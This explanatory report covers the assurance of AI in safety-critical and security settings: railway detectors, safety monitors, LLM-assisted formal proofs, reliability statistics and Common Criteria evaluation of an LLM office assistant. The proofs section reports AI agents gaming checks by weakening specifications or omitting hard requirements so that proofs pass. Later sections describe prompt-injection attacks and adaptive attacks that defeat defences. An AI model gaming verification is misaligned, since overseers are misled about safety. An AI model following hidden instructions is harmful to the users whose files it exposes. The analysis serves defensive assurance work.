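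Adding the checking program to the shield made the results worse. The program removed all false detections but also rejected many correct ones. In some runs, the network correctly recognised a signal that allowed the train to proceed. The signal then changed to stop, and the checking program rejected the new, correct detection, so the shield no longer intervened and the train ran past the signal.

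These percentages are weak evidence of what a good commercial detector could achieve, because the network was a research model that made more false detections than correct ones. More importantly, the shield could catch some missed signals because a map showed where to expect them, but no map shows where people will walk onto the track. A railway that relies on a camera to detect people has to certify the camera's performance in some other way, such as by measuring its error rate.

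### Unsafe stops and false alarms

Even a perfect monitor needs a safe action to fall back on. Stopping is usually safe for a train, but an aircraft in flight can't stop. The F-16's level turn works only if there is enough clear airspace. In EPSF's example of smoke beside the track, stopping could be more dangerous than driving past, so a monitor that always stops the train would sometimes cause harm. To choose correctly, the monitor would have to distinguish smoke from a person in the camera image, so it would again depend on the AI.

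An emergency stop can also do harm when there is no danger. Suppose a detector examines ten images per second and raises a false alarm once in every 100,000 images. Each train would stop without reason about every 2.8 hours. A fleet of 50 trains running 20 hours a day would make 360 such stops a day, enough to ruin a metro timetable and occasionally injure standing passengers. The operator could make the detector less sensitive, but it would then miss more people.

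Monitors don't always make a system less useful, though. *Aero-VPA* (2026) reports that an AI drone controller completed 7 of 36 missions without a safety shield and 20 with one, and that a repeat gave 6 and 19. The shield's corrections evidently helped a weak controller finish missions it would otherwise have failed, but almost half of the shielded missions still failed.

### Language models as development tools

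The second way to leave the AI out is to use it only during software development. The AI never runs on the train, so the certificate covers the program the AI helped write.

ter Beek and colleagues favour this use for language models on the railways. Besides drafting formal requirements, the models can suggest invariants and explain why a proof failed, while formal methods act as a "gatekeeper" that rejects unsafe results. This arrangement avoids the need to certify the AI itself. All the usual tests, safety analyses and outside audits would remain, and the supplier who signs the safety case would still be responsible for the product.

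Demand for such help may grow. According to ter Beek and colleagues, EN 50716 extends the strong recommendation of formal proof from the top two SILs to all four. The recommendation therefore now covers less critical equipment, whose suppliers rarely have specialists in proof.

The Roissy shuttle provides a precedent. Conventional tools wrote most of its B code, and proofs guarded against the tools' mistakes. A language model makes more mistakes and less predictable ones, but the same proofs can catch them. Trust in the code then depends on the prover and the translator, which need the evidence that the rail standards require for tools of their class.

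### Success rates of 2025 and 2026

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models wrote a program that provably meets a given formal specification. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, 44% in Verus, a verifier for Rust, and 27% in Lean, a proof assistant. The differences partly reflect the tools, since Dafny finds much of the proof automatically, while Lean needs more guidance. Adding a description of the task in ordinary language did not significantly change the success rates.

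Models do better when they receive a finished Dafny program and only have to add the hints its verifier needs. The 2026 thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* reports that the best single-model score on this test rose from about 68% to about 89%. Bursuc and colleagues give 96%, which counts every task that at least one model solved.

Counting that way is reasonable here because a developer can give the same task to several models and keep any answer that the verifier accepts. An 18% failure rate would be unacceptable in a brake controller, but in a development tool it only wastes computing time, provided that the verifier rejects all the wrong answers. These scores come from 2025 models, and current ones would probably do better.

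The closest test to the line 14 method, reported in *Event-B Agent* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), used Event-B. OpenAI's GPT-5 received written requirements for 27 systems, planned the refinement steps and wrote the models. Conventional tools then generated the proof obligations and tried to prove them. When a proof failed, GPT-5 repaired the model or the proof. This took an average of 74 minutes per system.

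| Measure | Event-B Agent | Other AI methods |
|---|---|---|
| Proof obligations proved | 97.9% | 89–96% |
| Requirements represented in the model | 97.1% | 89–93% |
| Requirements represented, with all their obligations proved | 93.8% | 69–76% |

This is an impressive result for a method that starts from prose, but it doesn't meet B's rule that every obligation needs a proof. Each system had 182 obligations on average, of which about four remained unproved. On the most complex third of the systems, the agent proved only 82% of the obligations that link one level of refinement to the next. Refinement carries the properties of the abstract model down to the code.

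The systems were also small, with at most 24 requirements each, whereas line 14 had 27,800 proof obligations. Some were well-known examples collected by Abrial, so GPT-5's training data may have included published solutions. Wang and colleagues expect that engineers could divide larger systems into parts, but their experiments don't test this at the scale of a metro.

### Proofs of the wrong thing

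The share of obligations proved can be misleading. Wang and colleagues warn that an AI can raise it by leaving out the difficult requirements, because a missing requirement produces no obligations.

They illustrate this with a program that has to find the smallest value in a list. GPT-5 on its own wrote a model that could stop at any position and return whatever value was there. The coding tool Cursor produced one that marked the search as finished before it began. A third system, PAT-Agent, produced a model that passed an automatic search for errors but worked only if the smallest value was 3.

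An AI that repairs its own work can also weaken the specification to make a proof succeed. In the earlier worked example, a programmer forgot the limit and wrote *front* := *front* + *d*, so the obligation to preserve *front* ≤ *limit* failed. Any of these changes would leave every remaining obligation provable:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Set *front* to min(*front* + *d*, *limit*) | The train stops at the limit |
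| Allow the operation only if *front* + *d* ≤ *limit* | The model no longer covers a train that is about to pass the limit |
| Assume that *d* is always 0 | The proof covers only a stationary train |
| Replace the invariant with *front* ≥ 0 | Nothing in the model mentions the limit |

Only the first change is a proper repair, though the second can be legitimate if something else stops the train in the excluded cases. In classical B, the second change would create a new proof obligation wherever another part of the program called the operation, which might expose the problem. In Event-B, an event whose condition is false doesn't happen, so the model could pass even if nothing would stop the real train in those cases.

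Such repairs often change the model. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, 38% of the agent's successful repair steps changed only the model, 34% changed only the proof and 19% changed both. Many of these changes were surely correct, such as adding the condition that a counter is at least 1, which was always true in that algorithm. But a prover can't distinguish a condition that is true of the real system from one that merely makes the proof easier.

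The simplest protection is to prevent the AI from changing the abstract model, the invariants or the assumptions. It could still write refinements and proofs but would have to report failure if it couldn't complete them. Sometimes the specification is wrong, as it was for some of the collision-avoidance networks. A person should then compare any proposed change with the original requirements before approving it.

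Engineers can also test a specification by giving the prover programs they know to be wrong. If the prover accepts a program that lets a train run past its limit, or one that never lets the train move, the specification is too weak. This test only detects mistakes that somebody has thought of, so it doesn't replace reading the formal model.

Errors in the prover are a greater risk when an AI uses it. An AI that makes thousands of attempts at a proof is more likely than an engineer to come across a false proof rule, and an attempt that uses the rule will look like a success. A second prover written by a different team reduces this risk. *Encoding Event-B Proof Rules in Prolog* (2026) describes such a prover for Event-B. It can export its proofs so that Rodin, the standard tool, can replay them.

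None of these precautions shows that the original specification describes a safe railway. Someone who understands railways still has to compare the abstract model with the written requirements, and the requirements with the real dangers. An AI that wrote everything below the abstract model would not shorten this work.

A language model could help the reviewer by explaining the formal model in plain words, but ter Beek and colleagues warn that people tend to accept convincing output even when it contains errors. If the AI has misread a requirement, its explanation and any tests it writes may repeat the mistake. Siemens's rule against deriving tests from the formal model therefore still applies.

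## Certifying the training process and the measured error rate

When a train relies on a camera-based detector to find people on the track, no simpler program can make up for the people it misses. A certifier can still examine how the developer made the detector and how often it errs on images not used to train it. Guidance on examining the development is well advanced. But railways demand failure rates far lower than anyone can confirm by testing, which is an old statistical problem.

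### From the operating domain to the safety case

The German research project safe.trAIn worked out the steps for a driverless regional train. It ran from January 2022 to March 2025, according to Fraunhofer, a research organisation that took part. In *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023), Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues, all at Siemens, describe the steps as a loop that starts again each time the developer improves the neural network.

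Engineers first define the operating domain. VDE, the electrical engineering association, initiated a German specification on this subject, which grew out of safe.trAIn. Zeller and colleagues leave open how to describe a domain precisely enough for a program to derive the test scenarios from the description.

The domain determines what data the developer needs. Suppose it lists four levels of light, five kinds of weather, five distances, four postures and three degrees of contrast between a person and the background. That makes 1,200 combinations. A detector that misses 1% of people would get through 300 test images without a miss only about 5% of the time, so a tester who wants to rule out such a miss rate in every combination needs 300 images for each, or 360,000 in total. The railway benchmark of Bätz and colleagues has 2,500 images. Developers can merge combinations that they expect to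 be equally difficult, but they have to justify doing so. The list can also omit relevant conditions that nobody thought of, such as people in wheelchairs in this example.

Picard and colleagues describe possible documentation for a camera system that reads light signals in place of the driver. One document sets general rules for datasets, another lists the requirements for this particular dataset, and a third explains how to check them. The work needs a railway operations expert to judge whether the images represent real service, a camera specialist who knows how the lens and image compression affect them, and a machine-learning specialist to handle the labels and statistics. Picard and colleagues call using a ready-made dataset a common but bad practice.

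One of their rules is to keep training and test images apart, which is easy to get wrong with video. A camera that takes ten images a second records 600 nearly identical pictures while the train waits a minute at a red signal. If the developer splits these at random between training and testing, most of the test images will have a near-copy among the training images, and the network can score well by memorising them. Keeping all the images from one journey in the same set avoids most of this.

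*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) describes a method for turning general concerns about machine learning into something an assessor can check. It applies the method to safe.trAIn's track detector, a network that marks which pixels of a camera image belong to the track. For each known weakness, engineers set a goal, break it down into verifiable requirements, and choose measures that supply the evidence. A requirement might set the share of track pixels that the network must find in heavy rain.

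Once the developer has trained the network, Zeller and colleagues test it in stages:

- alone, on images it was not trained on
- with the rest of the software, in a simulation
- on the train's own type of computer, with real sensors
- on a test track in "shadow mode", where it records its decisions but doesn't control the train
- on a test track, in control of the train

The results go into the safety case, which an independent assessor examines before the train enters service. From then on, the train has to detect unfamiliar conditions, switch to a safe state and send back data for the next version.

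Monitoring in service is much better at finding false alarms than misses. A false alarm stops the train, so somebody notices. When the detector misses a person who then steps off the track, its records show an ordinary journey. A driver would notice the person during a trial in shadow mode, but on a driverless train the railway would need a second kind of sensor to detect the miss.

safe.trAIn did not get as far as a train in service. DIN, the German standards institute, reports that the partners developed the driverless system as a concept and validated it in a virtual test field. The project therefore gives assessors a good list of evidence to request, but no operating record to show that a detector made in this way is safe enough.

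### The guides as they stand in 2026

Railways have had to look to other industries for guidance. safe.trAIn (2025) listed the lack of a rail safety standard for AI-based perception among its main challenges. The University of York's *AMLAS* is a guide to building the safety argument for a machine-learning component. LNE, France's national metrology and testing laboratory, certifies companies' processes for designing, developing, evaluating and maintaining AI. The European aviation safety agency, EASA (2026), has published a series of concept papers on AI and a first proposal for rules.

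Two standards are still in preparation. One is ARP6983/ED-324, from the aerospace bodies SAE and EUROCAE. The other is ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, which is not specific to any industry.

| Guide | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| *AMLAS* | Published in 2021 | One learned component, in six stages from scoping to deployment |
| LNE process certification | Launched in 2021 | A company's way of working |
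| EASA concept paper, issue 2 | Published in March 2024 | AI that assists people or works with them |
| EASA concept paper, issue 3 | Draft of June 2026 | Adds AI that acts with little or no human intervention |
| EASA rule proposal, NPA 2025-07 | Draft of November 2025 | AI that assists people or works with them |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft | Networks trained on labelled data and then frozen |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | In preparation | AI in or around safety functions |

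EASA expects evidence on how data were chosen and labelled, on performance within the declared operating domain, and on how the operator will detect a decline in performance during service. A driverless train would correspond to EASA's third level of AI, "advanced automation", which is the least settled part of its work. In June, EASA invited comments until 12 August on the draft that covers this level (EASA, 2026). *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the proposed rules cover only the first two levels, in which AI assists people or works with them. In September, EASA had not yet responded to the comments on these rules. A second proposal will adapt them to the separate branches of aviation.

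The aerospace standard has a narrower scope. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, the draft excludes networks that keep learning in service and the two strictest of aviation's five assurance levels, A and B. Picard and colleagues equate level A roughly with SIL 4, so even in aviation the standard would not cover a function as critical as line 14's train protection. This limit is sensible for a first edition, and it suggests that the industry does not trust the method for the most critical functions.

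The same presentation says that safety in machine learning is "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". Under this approach, a network that is known to make some mistakes can pass, as long as the rest of the aircraft can tolerate them. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The committee had aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's target is now 31 December.

In April 2026, ISO/IEC closed the comment period on part 3 of TS 22440, which contains examples. TS 22440 follows ISO/IEC's January 2024 technical report of the same title, which distinguishes AI inside a safety function, AI guarded by a conventional safety function, and AI that helps to develop a safety function. Only the first case needs the evidence described here, because in the other two a certifier can keep the AI outside the certified part.

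LNE's guide is the only one of these written for an outside body to use in issuing certificates, and its certificate covers the company's process. A certified process can still produce a poor detector, just as an approved process produced the wrong speed limit at La Milesse.

### Hours without a failure

Suppose dangerous failures occur at random, at a constant rate of *r* per hour. The chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−*rT*). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below *r*, a tester needs a trial so long that a system with rate *r* would have had only a 5% chance of getting through it:

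e^(−*rT*) = 0.05, so *T* ≈ 3/*r*

The last column of the table assumes that 1,000 trains each run the same software 20 hours a day with no failures.

| Rate to demonstrate, per hour | Hours needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁷ | 4.1 years |
| 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁸ | 41 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁹ | 410 years |

If one failure occurs, the tester needs about 4.7/*r* hours instead of 3/*r*.

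Butler and Finelli made this argument about conventional software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion that year with a different argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. An assessor who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees a system run for *T* hours without failing should give it only about even odds of surviving another *T* hours. To be more confident, the assessor needs strong beliefs based on other evidence, such as the quality of the development. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that anybody could justify beliefs strong enough for the most extreme reliability targets.

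Line 14 had this problem too. Nobody ran its software for 3 × 10⁸ hours before the line opened, and its assessors relied on proofs, reviews and the coded processor instead. Under the guides for AI, assessors are likewise meant to rely on good data management and controlled training. But a B proof rules out whole classes of error, while nobody has shown how much a well-managed dataset lowers the rate of dangerous misses.

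A detector can be tested in less time than it would take in normal operation, because it can only miss an obstacle when there is one, and testers can skip the hours in between. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) assumes that a freight train with no staff on board (GoA 4) meets an obstacle or badly degraded images twice a day. A target of 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour then allows 1.2 misses per million encounters. To show that a detector meets this target, testers would need 2.5 million encounters without a miss. They could stage these encounters with dummies or use recorded images.

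The 2.5 million encounters have to be unrelated to each other and typical of those in service, which is a demanding condition. If a detector got 2,500 unrelated images right, that would support only the claim that its miss rate is below 0.12%, and that limit is a thousand times too high.

### An obstacle detector with six channels

Actual detectors are far from the target. Gleirscher and colleagues concluded from published results that neither trained networks nor conventional image processing would get below a 2% error rate at the time. They therefore designed a detector for freight trains running at up to 120 km/h, with six channels that each have their own camera and image-processing program. The design exists only on paper, and the 4% miss rate for each channel is an assumption.

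The channels form three modules of two. In each module, one channel uses a trained network and the other uses conventional image processing, and the module reports an obstacle if either channel does. The train brakes unless all three modules report a clear track. An obstacle therefore goes unnoticed only if all six channels miss it. If their misses are unrelated, the probabilities multiply:

| Part of the detector | Chance of missing an obstacle | Dangerous failures per hour |
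|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.04 | 3.3 × 10⁻³ |
| One module | 0.04² = 0.0016 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| All three modules | 0.0016³ ≈ 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Target | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ |

The paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵ for one module, but its inputs lead to 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. The error doesn't affect the final figure, which is about 300 times better than the target. The target is at the lenient end of SIL 3. Gleirscher and colleagues justify it on the grounds that a freight train endangers fewer people in a collision than a passenger train.

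This design causes more false alarms, because any one channel can stop the train. In the earlier example, a detector with one false alarm per 100,000 images stopped a train about every 2.8 hours. Six such channels with unrelated false alarms would stop it about every 28 minutes.

### Misses that the channels share

The multiplication is valid only if the channels' misses are independent. If errors in successive images were also independent, a single camera that misses a person in 4% of images would miss that person in ten images in a row only about once in 10¹⁴ times. That figure is not credible, because a person in grey clothes against grey ballast is still hard to detect in the tenth image.

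Six cameras also look at the same grey clothes. Suppose one obstacle in 1,000 is so hard to see that all six channels miss it. The detector then fails dangerously 8.3 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour, about 830 times the target. Redundancy still cuts the miss rate from 4% to roughly 0.1%, which would save lives. But this is a 40-fold improvement, far less than the nearly ten-million-fold improvement calculated by multiplying the six channels' miss rates.

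To meet the target, no more than 1.2 obstacles in a million may go undetected by all six channels. Testing that claim takes 2.5 million encounters without a joint miss, as many as a single detector would need to meet the same target. Butler and Finelli made the same objection to redundant software in 1993: engineers who want to multiply small probabilities have to show that the failures are independent, and testing for independence takes as long as the tests they hoped to avoid.

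*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) had already given evidence against assuming that separately written programs fail independently. It compared 27 versions of one program, each by a different programmer, on a million test cases. Several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would if failures were independent. People who work separately still make errors on the same difficult cases, and networks trained on similar images probably do too.

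Gleirscher and colleagues propose a test for this problem. For each image, an algorithm finds the pixels that were essential to each channel's answer, and a statistical test checks whether the two sets of pixels are related. If they are, the developer has to retrain the network or change its structure. This is an imperfect measure, because two good channels should both rely on the pixels that show the person, so a relation can be a sign of quality. Channels that rely on different pixels can also still both fail at dusk. Counting the images that both channels miss would be more direct. With 10,000 obstacle images and a 4% miss rate for each channel, both should miss about 16 of the same images if they are independent, so 60 joint misses would suggest that they aren't. But a test of this size can't detect a failure that happens once in a million encounters.

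They also propose a way to look for types of obstacle that the network never recognises. It sorts the images the network classifies as obstacles into groups whose members the network treats alike. Testers then draw obstacle images until every group has appeared, and calculate how many more draws would probably reveal a missing group. By the same 3/*r* rule, a type that makes up one obstacle in a million has a 5% chance of not appearing in three million draws.

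Adding sensors that work on different principles helps more than adding cameras. Gleirscher and colleagues suggest radar and lidar. Lidar measures distances with laser pulses and doesn't need daylight or contrast, so it should find many of the people a camera misses at dusk, although heavy snow can hinder both lidar and cameras.

Under the railway standard EN 50129, this kind of redundancy counts as protection against random hardware faults, but not against errors built in by training. Gleirscher and colleagues would therefore base certification on ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products that takes such errors into account.

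### The driver as a yardstick

A railway could avoid these extreme numbers by requiring only that the detector be as good as the driver it replaces. Tagiew and Balaji cite accident data from one European region, where drivers avoided about 28% of collisions in good visibility and 12% in all conditions. Drivers avoid so few mainly because trains take so long a distance to stop. A train travelling at 160 km/h and slowing by 1 m/s every second needs almost a kilometre. In German field experiments, drivers typically noticed a person at 240 metres by day and at less than 60 metres by night.

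These percentages are not miss rates, because a driver who sees somebody at 240 metres but can't stop has still detected the person. Tagiew and Balaji's own 711 measurements don't supply a miss rate either. The cleaned data don't include the number of obstacles that drivers failed to notice, though it might be possible to work it out from the raw data, which are also public. The 43 drivers sat in simulators and sounded the horn when they saw an orange or brown cube. Several cubes appeared in each half-hour run, so the drivers had more reason to stay alert than in ordinary service, where they may meet no obstacle for weeks. A detector that only matched their results might therefore do better than drivers on the job.

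Using human drivers as the benchmark would keep the number of tests manageable. If drivers were found to miss 5% of obstacles, about 60 unrelated encounters without a miss would be enough to show that a detector does better. However, comparing average miss rates does not account for the fact that trains running the same network all miss the same people, whereas drivers' weaknesses vary.

Another option is to start with an easier task. According to Digitale Schiene Deutschland, Germany's rail digitalisation programme, the AutomatedTrain project is fitting two prototype trains for driverless trips to and from their sidings. The trains carry no passengers and run at up to 40 km/h, and the signalling system keeps them clear of other trains. At that speed the brakes in the example stop a train in 62 metres, so the camera doesn't need nearly as long a range. The project planned to present its results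 at the InnoTrans trade fair in 2026.

### When new weights make a new product

Developers of a detector will want to retrain it more often than railways update conventional software. Zeller and colleagues give three reasons: operators find anomalies, the surroundings change, or the law requires new test cases. Railways now go months or years between software updates because each reassessment takes so long.

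Strictly, every retraining makes a new product, so failure-free hours with the old network don't count towards the 3/*r* hours for the new one. Even the fleet of 1,000 trains needs 4.1 years to support a rate of 10⁻⁷, so a network that the developer retrains every year would never accumulate enough hours.

A direct comparison gives quicker but weaker evidence. Suppose the old network misses 400 of 10,000 test obstacles and the new one misses 300. The new network looks better, but it may have corrected 150 of the old misses and added 50 new ones. Few people would object to the change if those 50 were scattered at random, but the assessor should reject it if most of them were children. Assessors therefore need the list of new misses as well as the total.

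### Changes agreed in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration lets the maker of an AI-enabled medical device change it without a new application if the agency has already authorised a plan for the changes. Under guidance issued in 2024, the maker can submit this "predetermined change control plan" with the original application. The plan describes the intended changes, the method for making and testing them, and their likely effect on safety.

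A plan for the person detector might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| What may change | The training images and the weights |
| What must stay the same | The camera, the network's structure, the operating domain and the braking rule |
| Test | Images that the assessor keeps secret, with no increase in misses overall or in any category |
| Introduction | Shadow mode first, then a few trains, with the old version ready to reinstall |
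| Return to full approval | A failed test, or any change that the plan doesn't list |

The secret images become a less reliable test the more often they are used. Suppose a detector that should narrowly fail has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the developer submits 20 such versions with independent results, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Versions of the same network tend to make similar mistakes, so the real figure would be lower, but the assessor should still limit the number of attempts and replace the images regularly.

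The test also has to be large enough to detect an increase in the network's miss rate. Suppose a category, such as people lying down, has 100 test images, and retraining has raised the miss rate in that category from 1% to 3%. The new network still has about a 5% chance of missing none of the 100, and about a 20% chance of missing at most one, which is the old network's average. A plan therefore has to set a minimum number of images for each category as well as a maximum number of misses.

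## Evaluating an AI product against stated claims

A Common Criteria laboratory doesn't need a complete specification, because it examines a product only against the claims in its Security Target. The developer of an AI product could therefore claim only what a laboratory can check. Whether such limited claims would be useful to buyers depends on the product.

### A Security Target for an office assistant

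Take a language-model assistant that reads a company's files, answers staff questions about them and sends messages. A short Security Target might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Product | One version of the assistant: the model, and the program that fetches files and sends messages |
| Assets | The contents of the company's files |
| Attackers | An employee who wants a file they have no right to read; an outsider who can get a document into the company, for example by email |
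| Assumptions | Administrators set access rights correctly; the company verifies who is logged in |
| First claim | The assistant never sends a file, or its contents, to an unauthorised user |
| Second claim | The assistant refuses instructions hidden in documents |

The assumptions are deliberately modest. *SoK* (Patel, 2026), based partly on experience as an evaluator at an American laboratory, warns that developers can leave an evaluation with little to test by assigning too many security functions to the product's environment. If this developer assumed that the company prevents unauthorised access, the laboratory would have nothing to test.

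### Keeping files from unauthorised users

Suppose Anna is allowed to read the payroll file but Ben isn't. If the assistant can open every file, only the model's training stops it from telling Ben what Anna earns. The developer can instead have a conventional program fetch files using the access rights of the person asking. When Ben asks about salaries, the program won't pass the payroll file to the model, so the model can't reveal the file's contents however he words his question.

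When Anna asks, the model does receive the payroll file. It might then send the contents to Ben, by mistake or because another document told it to. The program therefore keeps a list, *opened*, of the files the model has received in this session, and lets a message out only if:

for every file *f* in *opened* and every recipient *r*, *r* may read *f*

This rule doesn't depend on the text of the message, so it works even if the model paraphrases the file. It prevents the kind of leak that the smart card's memory policy allowed. But it also blocks harmless messages. Once Anna has opened the payroll file, the assistant can't send Ben the lunch menu until she starts a new session.

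Starting a new session has to clear both the list and the model's memory of the conversation. If it cleared only the list, every message would pass the check, including any that revealed the salaries to Ben. The developer also has to route every outgoing connection through the check and must not train the model on staff conversations.

A laboratory could evaluate this claim today by reading the program's code, testing it with users who have different rights and looking for ways to bypass the check. The program has to handle any output from the model, just as line 14's safety software had to handle any output from the driving program. A developer making only the first claim could leave the model out of the Target of Evaluation and retrain it without affecting the certificate.

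Some experimental evidence supports putting the protection outside the model. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) placed three secrets in a model's instructions and had a second AI system try to extract them, adjusting its attempts based on the model's replies.

| Defence | Attempts before a critical leak |
|---|---|
| Screening of incoming messages | about 390 |
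| Security rules in the model's instructions | about 490 |
| Marking the user's text as data | about 840 |
| Ranking the developer's instructions above the user's | about 2,470 |
| Security rules at both ends of the instructions | about 2,770 |
| All of these together | none in 5,000 |
| A fixed filter on the model's answers | none in three runs of 5,000 |

Deep and colleagues conclude that every defence relying on the model broke. This is slightly too strong, since the combined defences leaked only fragments of the instructions and none of the secrets. The filter's perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the filter and the scoring program both searched for exact text and would have missed a secret revealed in another form. Most of the team work for a company that sells tools for checking such defences.

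This kind of filter can protect a password but not a file, because the model can summarise a file in its own words. The rule based on *opened* works better for files, since it doesn't depend on recognising their contents.

### Instructions hidden in documents

The second claim depends on the model's training. A language model receives the user's request and the document as one stream of text, and Deep and colleagues note that the model can't reliably tell trusted instructions from untrusted ones.

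The right behaviour is also unclear. Suppose a letter contains the sentence "Please return the signed form to the accounts department". The assistant should only report the request if Anna has asked for a summary, but it should probably send the form if she has asked it to deal with the letter. Nobody can write a rule that decides every case between these two.

The laboratory could still measure how often the assistant follows hidden instructions in a set of test documents, but the results depend heavily on whether the attacker can adapt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested two defences on a standard benchmark. The benchmark's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1%, while attacks that adapted to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Human participants also found 265 successful attacks against one defence and 178 against the other.

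*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks generally succeeded more than 90% of the time against twelve published defences in one study, and more than half the time against all eight in another. Most of these defences came from research papers, so a commercial product that combines several might do better. It would still need its own adaptive test, because a good score against fixed attacks evidently predicts very little about performance against adaptive ones.

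Even a true attack success rate of 1% would leave the product poorly protected. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance, an attacker who sends 100 documents has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and one who sends 300 has a 95% chance.

The developer can make less depend on the second claim. If the first claim holds, a hidden instruction cannot get files sent to the wrong person. A conventional program can also require Anna's confirmation before the assistant deletes or changes anything. A hidden instruction could still make the assistant give her a false summary of a contract, and no access rule would prevent that.

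### Certified products and draft standards

No Common Criteria body appears to have published a Protection Profile for a language-model assistant, and no such assistant appears to hold a certificate. The closest certified product is MindSpore, Huawei's software for building and running neural networks. Version 1.2 received an EAL2+ certificate in April 2022, and version 1.9 received an EAL4+ certificate two years later.

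Huawei's *MindSpore 1.9 Security Target* (2024) names one threat, which is that an attacker alters a picture so that it looks the same to people but the model misclassifies it. Huawei had to invent its own class of requirements for this. The claims are accuracy figures for named networks and sets of pictures. In one test, a network classifies 94.9% of ordinary pictures correctly, but none after an attack alters them. After MindSpore hardens it, the network classifies 43.6% of the attacked pictures correctly, but its accuracy on ordinary pictures falls to 83.5%.

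The pass marks for the hardened network are 34.8% and 66.8%, exactly 80% of Huawei's own results. Repeating the test therefore shows whether MindSpore performs about as well as Huawei measured, but not whether that is good enough for any particular use. Patel says it is unclear what a security requirement for a classifier should be, but Huawei's pass marks at least give a laboratory something to check.

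*Certification Report MindSpore v1.9* (Brown, 2024) states that the laboratory repeated all of Huawei's tests and spent six weeks on testing, which included attacks on hardened models with altered pictures from other AI software. The laboratory found no exploitable vulnerability. An attack could still beat the hardened network more than half the time without contradicting this result, because the Security Target claims no greater resistance. The certificate covers the hardening tool, "not the individual models themselves", so a company that builds a product with MindSpore does not receive a certificate for that product.

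Biometrics comes closest to having a Protection Profile for a learned function. Biometric iTC's *collaborative PP-Module for Biometric enrolment and verification* (2026) is a draft update of a module for devices that people unlock with a face or fingerprint. It defines separate error rates for accidental matches and attacks. The false match rate measures how often the device accepts strangers who make no effort to deceive it. Another rate measures how often a particular type of fake, such as a mask, succeeds. The module doesn't require a neural network, but phones commonly use one. Apple's Face ID, for example, uses neural networks both to match faces and to detect fakes, as iClarified's *Apple Posts Face ID Security Guide* explains.

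The same approach would be harder to apply to the assistant. A supporting document specifies which fakes evaluators should consider, and making a new kind of mask takes time and materials, whereas an attacker can write a new hidden instruction with very little effort or expense.

Guidance specific to AI is still at an early stage. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3's *Liaison Statement* (2026), from the group that maintains the Common Criteria as an ISO standard, lists two projects:

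- ISO/IEC 26160 will add notes on AI for evaluators and consider a class of AI security requirements. Work began in February 2026.
- ISO/IEC 25959 will adapt attack scoring to image recognition. It was a working draft in March.

The group is also studying whether the idea of a Target of Evaluation fits AI and cloud services, and has asked the Common Criteria user forum for contributions. Germany's federal security office, the BSI, has separate criteria, called AIC4, for AI cloud services. MindSpore describes using its tools to help a Huawei text-recognition service meet the AIC4 criteria, but an AIC4 assessment isn't a Common Criteria certificate.

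### Laboratory attacks and red-teaming

AI developers test their models by red-teaming, in which people or other AI systems try to make a model misbehave. Red-teaming resembles the laboratory's search for weaknesses, but red-teamers usually look for any harmful behaviour and report what they find, whereas a laboratory has to decide whether an attacker of a stated strength can defeat a stated claim.

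According to Patel, buyers tend to overestimate the laboratory's role, because evaluations against a Protection Profile typically consider only attackers with basic potential. For AI, even the usual search of public sources for known weaknesses is a problem. *ISO/IEC NP 25959*, the British Standards Institution's page on the attack-scoring proposal, counts about 2,750 research papers from 2022 to 2024 with "adversarial attacks" in the title, against 57 for "buffer overflow", a classic software flaw. No laboratory can work through that many papers in an evaluation meant to take a few months.

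Red-teaming could supply the adaptive attacks that this search lacks. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) uses a second language model as the attacker. The attacker needs only to send messages and read the replies, so a laboratory could do the same without access to the model's weights. Brown's report doesn't mention the MindSpore evaluators adapting their pictures to the hardened models. Unless they did, their penetration test was fairly weak by this standard.

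The laboratory would then have to decide when to stop testing. In the tests by Deep and colleagues, attacks achieved little for a long time and then suddenly succeeded. After 250 attempts, none of the added defences had failed completely, but five did within 2,770. A laboratory with a small budget could easily have passed a product shortly before its defences failed.

Repeatable results are harder to produce for a language model than for a firewall. The model may answer the same message differently the next time, so the laboratory would have to repeat each attack and report how often it worked. Patel also insists that a product must refuse for the right reason. If the assistant ignored a hidden instruction because it never read the page containing it, the test provides no evidence for the second claim.

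### Attack scores when AI does the work

Attack scores assume that time and expertise are scarce. Suppose an attack on the assistant would take a human expert a month, and an AI system can do it in a day for somebody with no special skill. The general table used for the firewall would give these points:

| Factor | Human expert | User of an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 4 | 0 |
| Expertise | 6 | 0 |
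| Knowledge of the product (public) | 0 | 0 |
| Access to the product (easy) | 1 | 1 |
| Equipment (ordinary) | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 1 |

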